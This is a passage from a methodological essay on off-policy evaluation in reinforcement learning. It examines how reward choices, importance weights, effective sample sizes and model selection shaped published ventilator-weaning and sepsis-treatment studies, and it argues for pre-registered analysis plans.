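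*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) uses this connection to compute visitation ratios for simulated robots and Atari games, where earlier ratio methods had performed badly. It also proves that reweighting rewards with these ratios gives exactly the same estimate as using the successor representation directly. The two estimates must therefore agree, as the article averages and self-normalisation must in the eight-row log, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is correct.

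When there are many states, the successor representation counts features of states instead of individual states. If the features are clicks and complaints, the third reward gives them weights of 1 and −2, and changing the weights requires only a new weighted sum. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) shows that one error bound can cover a whole range of such weights, which is a simple case of a bound that holds for all rewards at once. But someone has to choose the features in advance, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may miss important aspects of the environment. If the features left out complaints, the third reward would need a new fit.

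A transition model, which estimates from the log how actions lead from one state to the next, can also be reused to calculate a policy's value under any reward. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this approach both for a fixed list of rewards and for arbitrary ones. The sequential version of the doubly robust estimator can reuse its visitation ratio, but its value function has to be refitted for each new reward because it predicts the total future reward from each state.

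The zero point also matters for sequences. When the log covers only part of what a candidate policy would do, van der Laan and Kallus count its rewards only up to the first state and action that the log doesn't cover. If rewards are never negative, leaving out the rest can only reduce the total, so the result is a lower bound on the policy's value. If the site scores clicks as 0 and non-clicks as −1, the omitted rewards are zero or negative, so the same calculation gives an upper bound.

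## Choosing a reward for taking patients off ventilators

Doctors repeatedly decide whether a patient on a ventilator can breathe unaided, so a log of their decisions has the long sequences that make importance weights hard to manage. Keeping a patient on the ventilator too long raises the risk of infection and over-sedation. Taking the patient off too early can lead to reintubation, which means putting the breathing tube back in. Doctors disagree about how to balance these risks and tend to err on the side of waiting.

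*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care* (2017) used hospital records to learn a policy for taking patients off ventilators, and found that its method was very sensitive to how the reward weighted different risks. In response, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) asked in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* which weightings would let an analyst evaluate a policy with confidence from logged data. The analyst would then choose only among those weightings.

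### Three penalties and one set of estimates

The reward in each hour is a weighted sum of three penalties, $r = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$:

- Duration: a penalty for each hour on the ventilator after the first 48, growing from 0 towards 1. Ten hours past the limit it is 0.76.
- Reintubation: a penalty of 1 for each hour off the ventilator if the patient later needs the tube again.
- Vital signs: the share of monitored measurements outside their normal range, in each hour off the ventilator.

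The penalties enter $\phi$ as negative numbers, so a positive weight discourages the outcome. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1, because doubling all of them would not change which policy is best. (The printed duration formula has a minimum where the description requires a maximum, and would pay a bonus for the first 48 hours of ventilation.)

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value is too:

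$$V_w(\pi)=w\cdot\mu^\pi,\qquad \mu^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu^\pi$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each penalty that patients would incur on average under the policy. This is the successor representation for features, averaged over the patients' starting states. Suppose a policy's feature expectations are −2.0 for duration, −0.1 for reintubation and −1.5 for vital signs. Its value is −1.2 under equal weights and −0.76 under weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and we can compute the second value without reanalyzing the log. We can also compute the standard error for any weighting this way, as $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the three estimates.

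These savings apply to a fixed policy, but Prasad and colleagues train a new policy for each weighting, and each policy needs its own importance weights and its own three estimates. They compute the estimates, written $\hat\mu^\pi$, by per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies each hour's penalties by the product of the importance ratios up to that hour.

The formula printed in the 2019 preprint includes only the latest ratio, which would correct for the current decision but not for the earlier ones that brought the patient to that point. The published version, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020), gives the full product of ratios.

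Hospitals don't record the probability that a doctor would have chosen each action, so the analyst has to estimate $\pi_0$ as well. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) gives this as one reason for rejecting importance sampling, and evaluates its policies with a fitted model instead.

### The two tests

The consistency test asks whether the policy that a reward produces scores close to the doctors under that same reward. With $\mu^0$ for the doctors' feature expectations, the 2020 version requires

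$$\frac1{\Delta_c}\;\le\;\frac{w\cdot\mu^0}{w\cdot\mu^\pi}\;\le\;\Delta_c .$$

The reasoning is that the doctors' choices were imperfect but sensible, so a reward that departs sharply from them probably omits something. But the test compares scores, not actions, so a policy can treat patients quite differently from the doctors and still pass.

The evaluability test asks whether the policy's lower confidence bound lies close to its estimated value:

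$$V_{\text{lb}}\;\ge\;(1-\Delta_e)\,w\cdot\hat\mu^\pi .$$

(The preprint states this correctly in its text, but its displayed formula has the inequality reversed, which would admit only rewards with loose bounds.) The lower bound comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality. If $N$ is the number of hospital stays, $\hat\sigma^2$ the sample variance of their weighted returns and $b$ the largest possible size of a weighted return, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true value is above

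$$V_{\text{lb}}=\hat V-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

Prasad and colleagues bound each penalty separately to keep the test linear in the weights. They use the lower end of a penalty's range where its weight is positive and the upper end where its weight is negative. This method is cautious because errors in the three penalties may partly cancel.

They are less cautious with the last term of the bound, which they absorb into the threshold $\Delta_e$. That term accounts for the possibility that a rare stay with an enormous weight is missing from the log, and it can be very large when sequences are long. Take a 20-hour stay in which the doctors had a 50% chance of making each choice the policy would make, with rewards discounted by 0.9 per hour. The largest weighted return is then about 36,000 times the largest unweighted one. With 3,883 stays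 and 95% confidence, the omitted term would be about 80 times the largest unweighted return, so no reward could pass. Without the term, the test measures how much the weighted returns vary in this log and no longer provides a guarantee.

Both tests also work only when the values are positive. If the estimate is −2 and $\Delta_e$ is 0.4, the lower bound would have to be at least −1.2, which is above the estimate itself. Prasad and colleagues therefore add a constant to the reward, but this brings back the problem of the zero point, because a large enough constant makes any reward consistent. Suppose the doctors' value is −4, the policy's is −2, and the threshold is 1.8. Adding 5 gives 1 and 3, a ratio of 3, so the reward fails. Adding 10 gives 6 and 8, a ratio of 1.33, so it passes.

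### Searching for the nearest reward that passes

An analyst starts with a preferred weighting, such as a penalty on duration alone. The algorithm trains a policy for it, estimates the policy's feature expectations and applies both tests. If the weighting fails a test, that test gives a linear inequality that rules out the weighting and many similar ones. The algorithm then finds the weights that satisfy the inequality and are closest to the original ones, perturbs them at random and repeats. The final reward averages the weights from all the rounds, and the final policy is a random mixture of the policies from those rounds.

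If training and estimation were exact, the passing weightings would form a convex set, so any average of them would also pass. But because the policies are approximate and the estimates noisy, the averaged reward may fail, and an analyst should test it separately.

Prasad and colleagues tested the search on a simulated HIV treatment where they knew the reward behind the logged decisions. The search started with weights of −0.33 on virus count and 0.33 on white blood cells and moved them to −0.11 and 0.57, close to the true −0.1 and 0.5. The weight on drug use barely moved, from −0.33 to −0.32, although the paper lists the true weight as 0.4, which may be another sign error.

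### What an effective sample of two means

The ventilator data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records that many sepsis studies also use. Prasad and colleagues used 3,000 admissions to train policies and kept 3,883 for testing. All 6,883 ended with the patient's successful discharge, so the log can't be used to evaluate a reward that counts deaths.

They measured overlap by the effective sample size, after shortening each test stay to about 20 time steps. The reward affects the effective sample size only through the policy it produces.

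| Starting reward | Adjusted weights, 2019 (duration, reintubation, vital signs) | Effective sample size, 2019 | Effective sample size, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 2.0 → 13.3 | 8 → 14 |
| Reintubation only | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 24.6 → 32.7 | 304 → 352 |
| Vital signs only | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 113.1 → 119.1 | 32 → 37 |
| Equal weights | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 79.9 → 95.6 | 16 → 33 |

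In the preprint, the 3,883 test stays provide about as much information on the duration-only policy as two patients treated under it would. If 10% of patients would need reintubation under that policy, a sample of two would have no reintubations 81% of the time and a rate of 50% or 100% otherwise. For a continuous outcome, the standard error would be 0.71 times the standard deviation between patients. Detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power requires an effective sample of about 200, which none of the preprint's policies reaches, even after adjustment.

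Picking the highest-scoring policy makes this worse. If an analyst compares ten equally good policies under one reward, each with an effective sample size of two and independent errors, the best score exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard errors on average. That is 1.1 times the standard deviation in reward between patients, far more than any plausible benefit from better timing.

Effective sample sizes shrink this much because a policy has to keep matching the doctors' decisions. If a deterministic policy matched them 90% of the time, independently at each step, about 470 of the 3,883 stays would match it for all 20 steps, compared with about three at 70%. A reward that penalises only time on the ventilator favours taking patients off sooner than the doctors did, so mismatches are common.

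The adjustment raised the effective sample size in all eight comparisons. But the 2019 and 2020 versions give different results for which reward can be evaluated best from the log, even though they divide the data the same way. From the first version to the second, the effective sample size fell from 79.9 to 16 for equal weights and rose from 24.6 to 304 for reintubation alone. An analyst who used these numbers to choose a reward would have chosen a different one each year.

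### What the tests favour

The tests reject rewards whose policies the log can't assess, which helps prevent claims of improvement based on as little evidence as two patients would provide. They also favour rewards that resemble existing practice. In the 2020 version, the weightings that passed clustered at large negative weights on the duration penalty, which reward keeping patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues expected the doctors to be biased in this direction, and suggest that the admitted weightings can help reveal such a bias. But if doctors wait too long, a reward that would correct them is among the least likely to pass. The consistency test also rejects large improvements, and at the 2020 threshold a policy worth twice as much as the doctors' fails.

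A clinician needs to check the adjusted weights. When the search started from vital signs alone, it gave reintubation a weight of −0.06 in the preprint and −0.21 in the 2020 version, so both versions reward the policy when a patient has to be reintubated.

Adjusting the reward also changes the objective. The increase from 2.0 to 13.3 does not reduce the uncertainty about the duration-only policy's value under its own reward. An analyst who is sure of the objective can restrict the policy instead. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for ventilator settings in Covid-19 patients by allowing a policy to move air pressure or oxygen by at most one step from the current setting. This keeps the policy closer to the logged decisions without changing the reward.

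The analyst chooses the thresholds, and they matter a great deal. In the preprint, a policy's estimated value could be 0.53 to 10 times that of the doctors' policy, and its lower bound had to be at least 10% of the estimate. The 2020 thresholds narrowed the range to 0.56 to 1.8 times and raised the required lower bound to 60% of the estimate.

The bound also doesn't account for the number of rewards tried. The search computes a new bound in every round and uses the results to decide which reward to try next. For 20 rewards fixed in advance, dividing $\delta$ by 20 would be enough, and would widen the main term of a 95% bound by about 35%. It isn't enough here, because the search could have tried many other weightings if the log had come out differently. A bound that holds jointly for all weightings would cover them.

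### Later ways of choosing a reward

Roggeveen and colleagues kept several rewards and looked for policies that did well under all of them. Their reward combined short-term changes in breathing measurements with a final score for survival, length of stay and discharge destination, and they tried six relative weights from 0.25 to 8. They trained each policy under one weighting and evaluated it under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good under their own weighting, but 44% of those failed under the others. This method works well for finding policies that depend on an arbitrary weight. It protects less well against luck, because every weighting was tested on the same set of only about 335 admissions, so a policy that happened to suit those patients could pass all six evaluations.

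A reward can also be chosen without evaluating any policy. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) had a language model write candidate rewards for three intensive-care tasks, then scored each candidate by its correlations with what happened to the logged patients. A candidate scored well if it gave higher totals to patients who survived and stayed stable, to stays with recent measurements, and to improvements achieved with little treatment. These scores need no importance weights, but they don't show whether the log can evaluate the policy that the chosen reward produces. On the ventilation task, that policy matched the doctors' combined settings at about 24% of hourly steps among survivors, and every patient spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator. Xu and colleagues still used importance sampling to estimate the policy's return, which came to about −18 to −19, against −57 for the doctors.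 An effective sample size would help show how many patients this difference depends on.

Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, chose the reward under which off-policy evaluation best separates a known good policy from a known bad one. This requires an outside standard for which policy is good. In their test on a simulated moon landing, they standardised each policy's returns, which sets both averages to zero, so the differences in average return, around $10^{-16}$, were rounding error. A different reward scored best on each of their three measures of separation.

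For recommendation systems, *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* treats the weights as actions and picks those with the highest lower bound on one fixed main reward, so a weighting can't win merely because its own value is easy to estimate. This approach suits a site that has agreed on a main goal, but the doctors in the ventilator problem disagree about what the main goal should be.

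A precise estimate can also be wrong. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated policies for drugs that prevent blood clots, using 14 rewards and the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of about 94, so Rhee used a model-based estimator instead. One reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. Under this reward, the estimated gain over the doctors was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which is still significant after correcting for 14 rewards. Rhee then subtracted from both outcomes a model's predictions based on the patient's condition on admission, and the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

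Subtracting a prediction based only on admission data can't change the true difference between two fixed policies, because both would start with the same patients. The drop must come from errors in the evaluation model, from a different policy learned under the new reward, or from removing the separate terms for death and good recovery. The original p-value came from 15 cross-validation runs that reused the same patients, so it mainly shows that the runs agreed. The original reward would have passed a test based only on the precision of that estimate.

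## Sepsis treatment: many rewards on one hospital database, and what pre-registration could fix

Researchers have used the MIMIC records even more often to study sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. They disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when. Most of the studies sort fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, including none, which makes 25 possible actions every four hours. The studies differ more in their reward functions than in their actions.

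### Four rewards for the same decision

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used the simplest reward, 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Survival matters most to patients, but this reward arrives only once, after up to 18 decisions. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that such sparse rewards make off-policy estimates more variable.

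Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, added rewards along the way. They used the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The reward for each four-hour step is

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbf 1(\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}) \;-\; 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} \;-\; 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}),$$

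and the patient earns 15 for surviving or loses 15 for dying. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients before settling on these. With the chosen set, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L costs 1.52 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale.

The tanh function caps the effect of large lactate changes, so the lactate terms can add up to a positive reward even when lactate ends where it started. If lactate jumps by 3 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next three, the terms total +2.6 before discounting. Riachi and colleagues describe a form of intermediate reward that avoids this. It gives each state a score and rewards the discounted next score minus the current one, and adding this reward never changes which policy is best. They note that Raghu's reward doesn't have this form.

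In a 2018 study that Riachi and colleagues review, Peng and colleagues trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death and rewarded falls in the log-odds of that risk. A fall in risk from 30% to 20% earns a reward of 0.54. But the model learned from patients who received their doctors' usual care, so a low predicted risk may depend on treatment that the candidate policy would withhold.

The newest of the four rewards comes from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, the successor database. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate each stay from its summary, on a scale from 1 (a rapid and possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to better-rated stays. On 150 summaries, the model's ratings agreed with doctors'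 ratings about as well as the doctors' ratings agreed with each other. Unlike a survival reward, this one can score a full recovery above survival with lasting damage.

| Study | Scale of the reward | How the study judged its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues, 2018 | ±100 at the end | Self-normalised importance sampling |
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | ±15 at the end, smaller amounts at each step | Mortality plotted against the gap between recommended and actual doses, plus a doubly robust estimate they warned might be unreliable |
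| Peng and colleagues, 2018 | Change in log-odds at each step | Doubly robust estimate with normalised weights |
| Tan and colleagues, 2026 | Between −1 and 1 at each step | Regression of outcomes on the gap between recommended and actual doses |

Tan and colleagues call it "ill-posed" to compare policies by their estimated values when each has a different reward. An analyst can still score all the policies under one common outcome, such as 90-day survival, but should choose that outcome before seeing the results.

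Similar rewards can also lead to opposite advice. Riachi and colleagues report that one policy trained on SOFA-based rewards recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) adapted Raghu's reward to hourly decisions with nine possible actions. The resulting policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them to these patients about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide to stop treatment, and that their data did not record these decisions.

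### Five hundred models and one winner

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models on a random 80% of 17,083 MIMIC admissions and scored them on the other 20%. Each model used a different grouping of patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as one state. The researchers estimated the value of each resulting policy and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.

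They reported that this bound exceeded the 95% upper bound for the doctors' policy, "provided that enough models were built". But adding models can raise the highest bound but never lower it, even if the later policies are no better. If each bound has a 5% chance of exceeding its policy's true value, about 25 of the 500 will, and choosing the highest bound favours those 25.

The candidate policies probably differed substantially. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, repeated a similar clustering on MIMIC patients from four new random starting points, using 100 clusters. The resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. When policies differ this much, the errors in their value estimates are less correlated, so the winner's curse is larger.

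Komorowski and colleagues then tested the selected policy on a held-out log of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. The policy was already fixed, so choosing it from 500 candidates could not inflate this second estimate. The estimate was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The new log didn't record 90-day survival, so they used survival to hospital discharge as the reward.

The gap is too large to be plausible. Gottesman and colleagues, whose team included Komorowski, give a rough conversion between a policy's value and its mortality rate $m$:

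$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}(1-2m).$$

If a record fills all 72 hours, the discount factor of 0.99 is applied to the final reward 17 times. The hospitals' actual mortality of 16.4% then gives a value of 57, close to the estimate for the doctors. A policy under which nobody died would score 84.3, so the estimate of 84.5 implies that better dosing of fluids and vasopressors would prevent essentially every death.

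The spread of the estimate suggests how this happened. Komorowski and colleagues recalculated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the patients, and the middle half of the results ran from 84.3 to 87.7. A survivor with 18 four-hour steps earns 84.3, and one with 14 steps earns 87.8. In a separate check with delayed laboratory results, the median was 85.1 and the upper quartile was 86.0, which are the rewards for survivors with 17 and 16 steps. This pattern would arise if nearly all the weight in many resamples fell on one survivor, or on a few with stays of equal length.

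### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues measured this problem on 19,275 MIMIC patients. They learned a policy on 80% of them and evaluated it on the other 3,855, repeating the split 50 times. On average, only 25 test patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, so the others had zero weight. The matching patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

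Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by "softening" their policy, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. This gives every patient some weight. But if the 1% is split evenly among the other actions, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, assuming both actions were equally likely under the doctors' policy. Softening would therefore barely change the effective sample size.

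When Gottesman and colleagues compared several policies using self-normalised weights, the policy of never treating anyone scored highest. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match this policy, and doctors withhold these treatments because those patients are less ill. The estimate therefore reflects how mild cases fare without treatment and doesn't show what would happen if doctors stopped treating severe ones.

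The choice of estimator also changed the ranking. The learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors under a doubly robust estimator, but this advantage disappeared under importance sampling without a model. A purely model-based estimate put the learned policy's value at about 70, although a policy with no deaths would be worth only about 50 at the study's discount factor.

A learning algorithm can also learn to recommend withholding treatment before anyone evaluates it. Riachi and colleagues explain that doctors treat nearly all severe cases aggressively, and many of those patients still die. The log therefore links aggressive treatment to poor outcomes, but has almost no untreated severe cases to show that withholding treatment would be worse. A fitted model has to extrapolate to such cases, and the algorithm can choose to withhold treatment because the model predicts a higher value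 for it. A model-based evaluation can repeat the error. Komorowski and colleagues limited this risk by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times.

Many sepsis studies, including Komorowski's, also plot mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. The plots are usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where doctors gave the recommended dose. Gottesman and colleagues produced similar curves for a random policy and a no-treatment policy. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the distance from any policy that recommends little treatment. Most of the dose levels were also so close to zero on the plot's scale that different policies looked alike.

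Tan's regressions improve on these plots by adjusting for age, early severity and other illnesses, but they don't adjust for later deterioration. Tan found that patients received more drugs when their treatment differed from the learned policy, but any policy that recommends low doses would tend to produce this result. The comparison included a random policy, which showed only weak associations with outcomes, but a no-treatment policy would have been a harder test.

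### The dispute over the 2018 policy

Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, re-examined the 2018 work and found that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. The original team, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimator scores the zero-drug policy on the healthiest patients only, but denied that this affected their own policy. They argued that an algorithm biased towards untreated patients would have recommended no drugs, whereas their policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that the doctors' treatment was closer to the zero-drug policy than their own policy was, but scored lowest of the three.

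The first argument shows that the policy is not effectively a zero-drug policy. The second is weaker. Scoring the doctors on their own log gives every patient about the same weight, so this bias can't raise their score however lightly they treat. Neither argument shows which patients determined the score of 84.5. A table of the most heavily weighted patients, with their severity and length of stay, would have settled much of the dispute.

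The reply did include evidence that the policy avoids rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That is reassuring for a single decision, but if doctors choose each recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 will match the policy for three steps in a row. The team also simulated patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. Their model therefore reproduces the doctors' results, but this check doesn't test it on the actions where the two policies differ.

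Some of the disagreement was about the cohort and the reward. Jeter's analysis used 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and Komorowski and colleagues objected that this leaves out the hard decision of whether to start a drug at all. Jeter also wanted more attention to avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered, citing trials, that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen survival, which is also a reason for caution about rewards such as Raghu's. They stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for patients and needed prospective testing.

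### Selection across teams

By March 2019, Komorowski and colleagues knew of well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset. The arithmetic for twenty rewards also applies to teams. If 15 teams each test one policy that is no better than the doctors' treatment, and their errors are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one finds an improvement at the 5% level. Each team has run only one test, so it has nothing to correct for. But if only the successful team publishes, readers won't know about the other 14.

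Real teams also try many policies, rewards and estimators. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposed a new reward and a new off-policy estimator together. When both change, a higher score than in earlier papers doesn't show that the policy is better.

Splitting the data at random within each paper doesn't solve this. If 15 teams each hold out a random 20% of the same patients, about 96% of the patients are in at least one test set, and nearly all of them are also in another team's training set. Later teams also adopt variables, dose levels and settings from earlier papers, whose authors had already seen results on these patients. Moving to MIMIC-IV helps only partly, because it comes from the same Boston hospital and its years (2008 to 2019) overlap with those of MIMIC-III (2001 to 2012).

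Because the teams use the same patients, their errors are correlated. This reduces the winner's curse but also makes agreement between papers weaker evidence. If doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the records, the same bias can appear in every paper, and averaging the papers' results won't remove it.

Using another hospital's records helps most when the policy stays fixed. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, used a 90-day survival reward at 14 Pennsylvania hospitals, but they learned a new policy there and so did not test the Boston one. Tan and colleagues trained a second version of their reward using only variables available in both Boston and Amsterdam, then applied it without refitting to 4,404 Amsterdam patients, where its correlations with outcomes followed a similar pattern. But they retrained the policies on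 the Amsterdam data. The retrained policies ranked in the same order as before, though their associations with outcomes were weaker. This supports the reward and the method more than any particular treatment rule.

### A vasopressin rule tested at 227 other hospitals

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), tested a treatment rule at hospitals that were not used to develop it. The rule covers when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They developed it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

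The reward combined survival with short-term improvements, using coefficients that the paper describes as predetermined. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), a review for intensive-care doctors, lists the points:

- −20 for death
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 for a lower SOFA score within six hours
- +1 for lower lactate within six hours
- +1 for raising low blood pressure to 65 mmHg or more within four hours
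- +1 for a lower norepinephrine dose within four hours

In the external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors did so in 31%. Self-normalised importance sampling estimated that the rule would earn 31 more points than the doctors, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. About 41% of the external patients died, so avoiding the −20 penalty for death would add only about 8 points per patient even if every patient survived. The rest has to come from hours survived and short-term improvements.

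The hourly points are an odd measure of success. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours gets the same score for survival as one who dies there after 44 hours. Follow-up in the study also ended after 12 hours without norepinephrine, so a patient who recovers quickly can stop receiving hourly points early.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave equal weight to all the reward components other than death, the learned policy no longer scored higher than the doctors, according to The Bottom Line. Evaluating a policy on a large external log reduces random error and tests whether a result holds in other hospitals, but it can't determine whether a SOFA improvement should count for three points or one. The Bottom Line also objects that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

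In a separate analysis of mortality, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The points shaped the rule but weren't used to measure this outcome. The association could still reflect differences between patients. The Bottom Line reports an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor linked to both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could explain it.

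Severity is one obvious candidate. Rimawi's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (2025) reports higher mortality among patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels, and concludes that severity when they received it mattered more than exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care director Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than doctors.

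### What a registered plan would have to fix

Pre-registration means recording a dated analysis plan before examining the data that will decide the result. OVISS's "predetermined" coefficients are a step towards this, but only a dated record would show when the team chose them and what it had already seen. The sepsis studies show which choices a plan needs to cover.

| Part of the plan | What to record | Example from the sepsis studies |
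|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Inclusion rules, exclusions, hours of data | One database and one definition of sepsis gave 17,083, 17,898 and 19,275 patients in three studies |
| Reward | Formula, coefficients, scale, discounting | Changing the weights removed the gain in reward in OVISS |
| Estimator | Method, model of the doctors' choices, time horizon, softening | The learned policy's advantage depended on the estimator in the study by Gottesman and colleagues |
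| Weight clipping | The cap, or that there is none | OVISS capped weights in its mortality analysis, and The Bottom Line asks how many the cap affected |
| Candidate list | Every policy, or the code and random seeds that will produce them | Komorowski's team built 500 models |
| Comparator | Actual outcomes or a model of the doctors | OVISS compared its rule with a policy trained to copy the doctors |
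| Decision rule | Smallest worthwhile gain, confidence level, minimum effective sample size | Policies with very few matching patients can still score well |

The cohort rules can matter as much as the reward. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the record and died within the next 24 hours. They reasoned that doctors had given up on saving these patients, so the decisions no longer aimed at survival. But the rule removes patients who died after vasopressors were stopped and keeps those who survived, which could make stopping look safer than it is. The team said it had set its exclusion criteria beforehand, which prevents adjusting them to improve the result but doesn't remove this bias.

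Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show one way to choose an estimator before seeing the real results. They compared four methods on a simulated sepsis task, where they could check the true value of each policy. Fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's long-run value directly, without modeling how patients' conditions change, ranked the policies best. A pre-registered plan also has to fix the chosen method's settings, because even small ones can matter. For example, if a policy is softened by just 1% per step, the softened version follows the original through all 18 steps only 83% of the time.

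The decision rule should also include policies that ought to fail, such as never treating anyone or treating at random. If either would pass the test, then passing is no evidence for the learned policy. Under this rule, Gottesman's importance-sampling comparison would not have counted as evidence for the learned policy, because the no-treatment policy would also have passed.

### When the analysts already know the data

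A plan pre-registered today for a sepsis study on MIMIC can prevent further adjustments, but it can't show that the original choices were independent of earlier results on the same patients. Anyone designing a sepsis reward has probably read which rewards and policies did well on these records, and may have worked with the records for years.

Public validation data also become less useful as a test each time they are reused. The eICU database that OVISS used is a public sample from the larger collection on which Komorowski's team tested its policy. OVISS obtained its largest external log, with 6,251 patients from Pennsylvania, under a data-sharing agreement. A hospital that shares restricted data like these could withhold the outcomes until the researchers have registered their plan, so the registration date would show that the plan came before they saw those outcomes.

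Registration also doesn't limit the number of teams, so some will still succeed by chance. But a public registry lets readers count the attempts, including unpublished ones, and correct for them.

Pre-registering an analysis cannot add overlap or record the reasons behind a doctor's choice. Gottesman's learned policy would still have matched only 25 test patients even if the team had registered every step. When a policy differs this much from existing practice, researchers need to either study a smaller change that the log can support or test the policy prospectively.

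## A thousand tries on one validation log, and choosing by a lower bound instead

Komorowski's team knew how many sepsis models it had built, but tuning software often makes as many comparisons without anyone counting them. Most learning methods have hyperparameters, settings that the analyst fixes before training, such as the type of model or how strongly a policy favours the action it rates highest. The software trains a policy under one combination of settings after another, scores each policy on a validation log, and returns the one with the highest score. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura (2024) tested whether such a search improves the policy's true value.

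### The score rose and the true value did not

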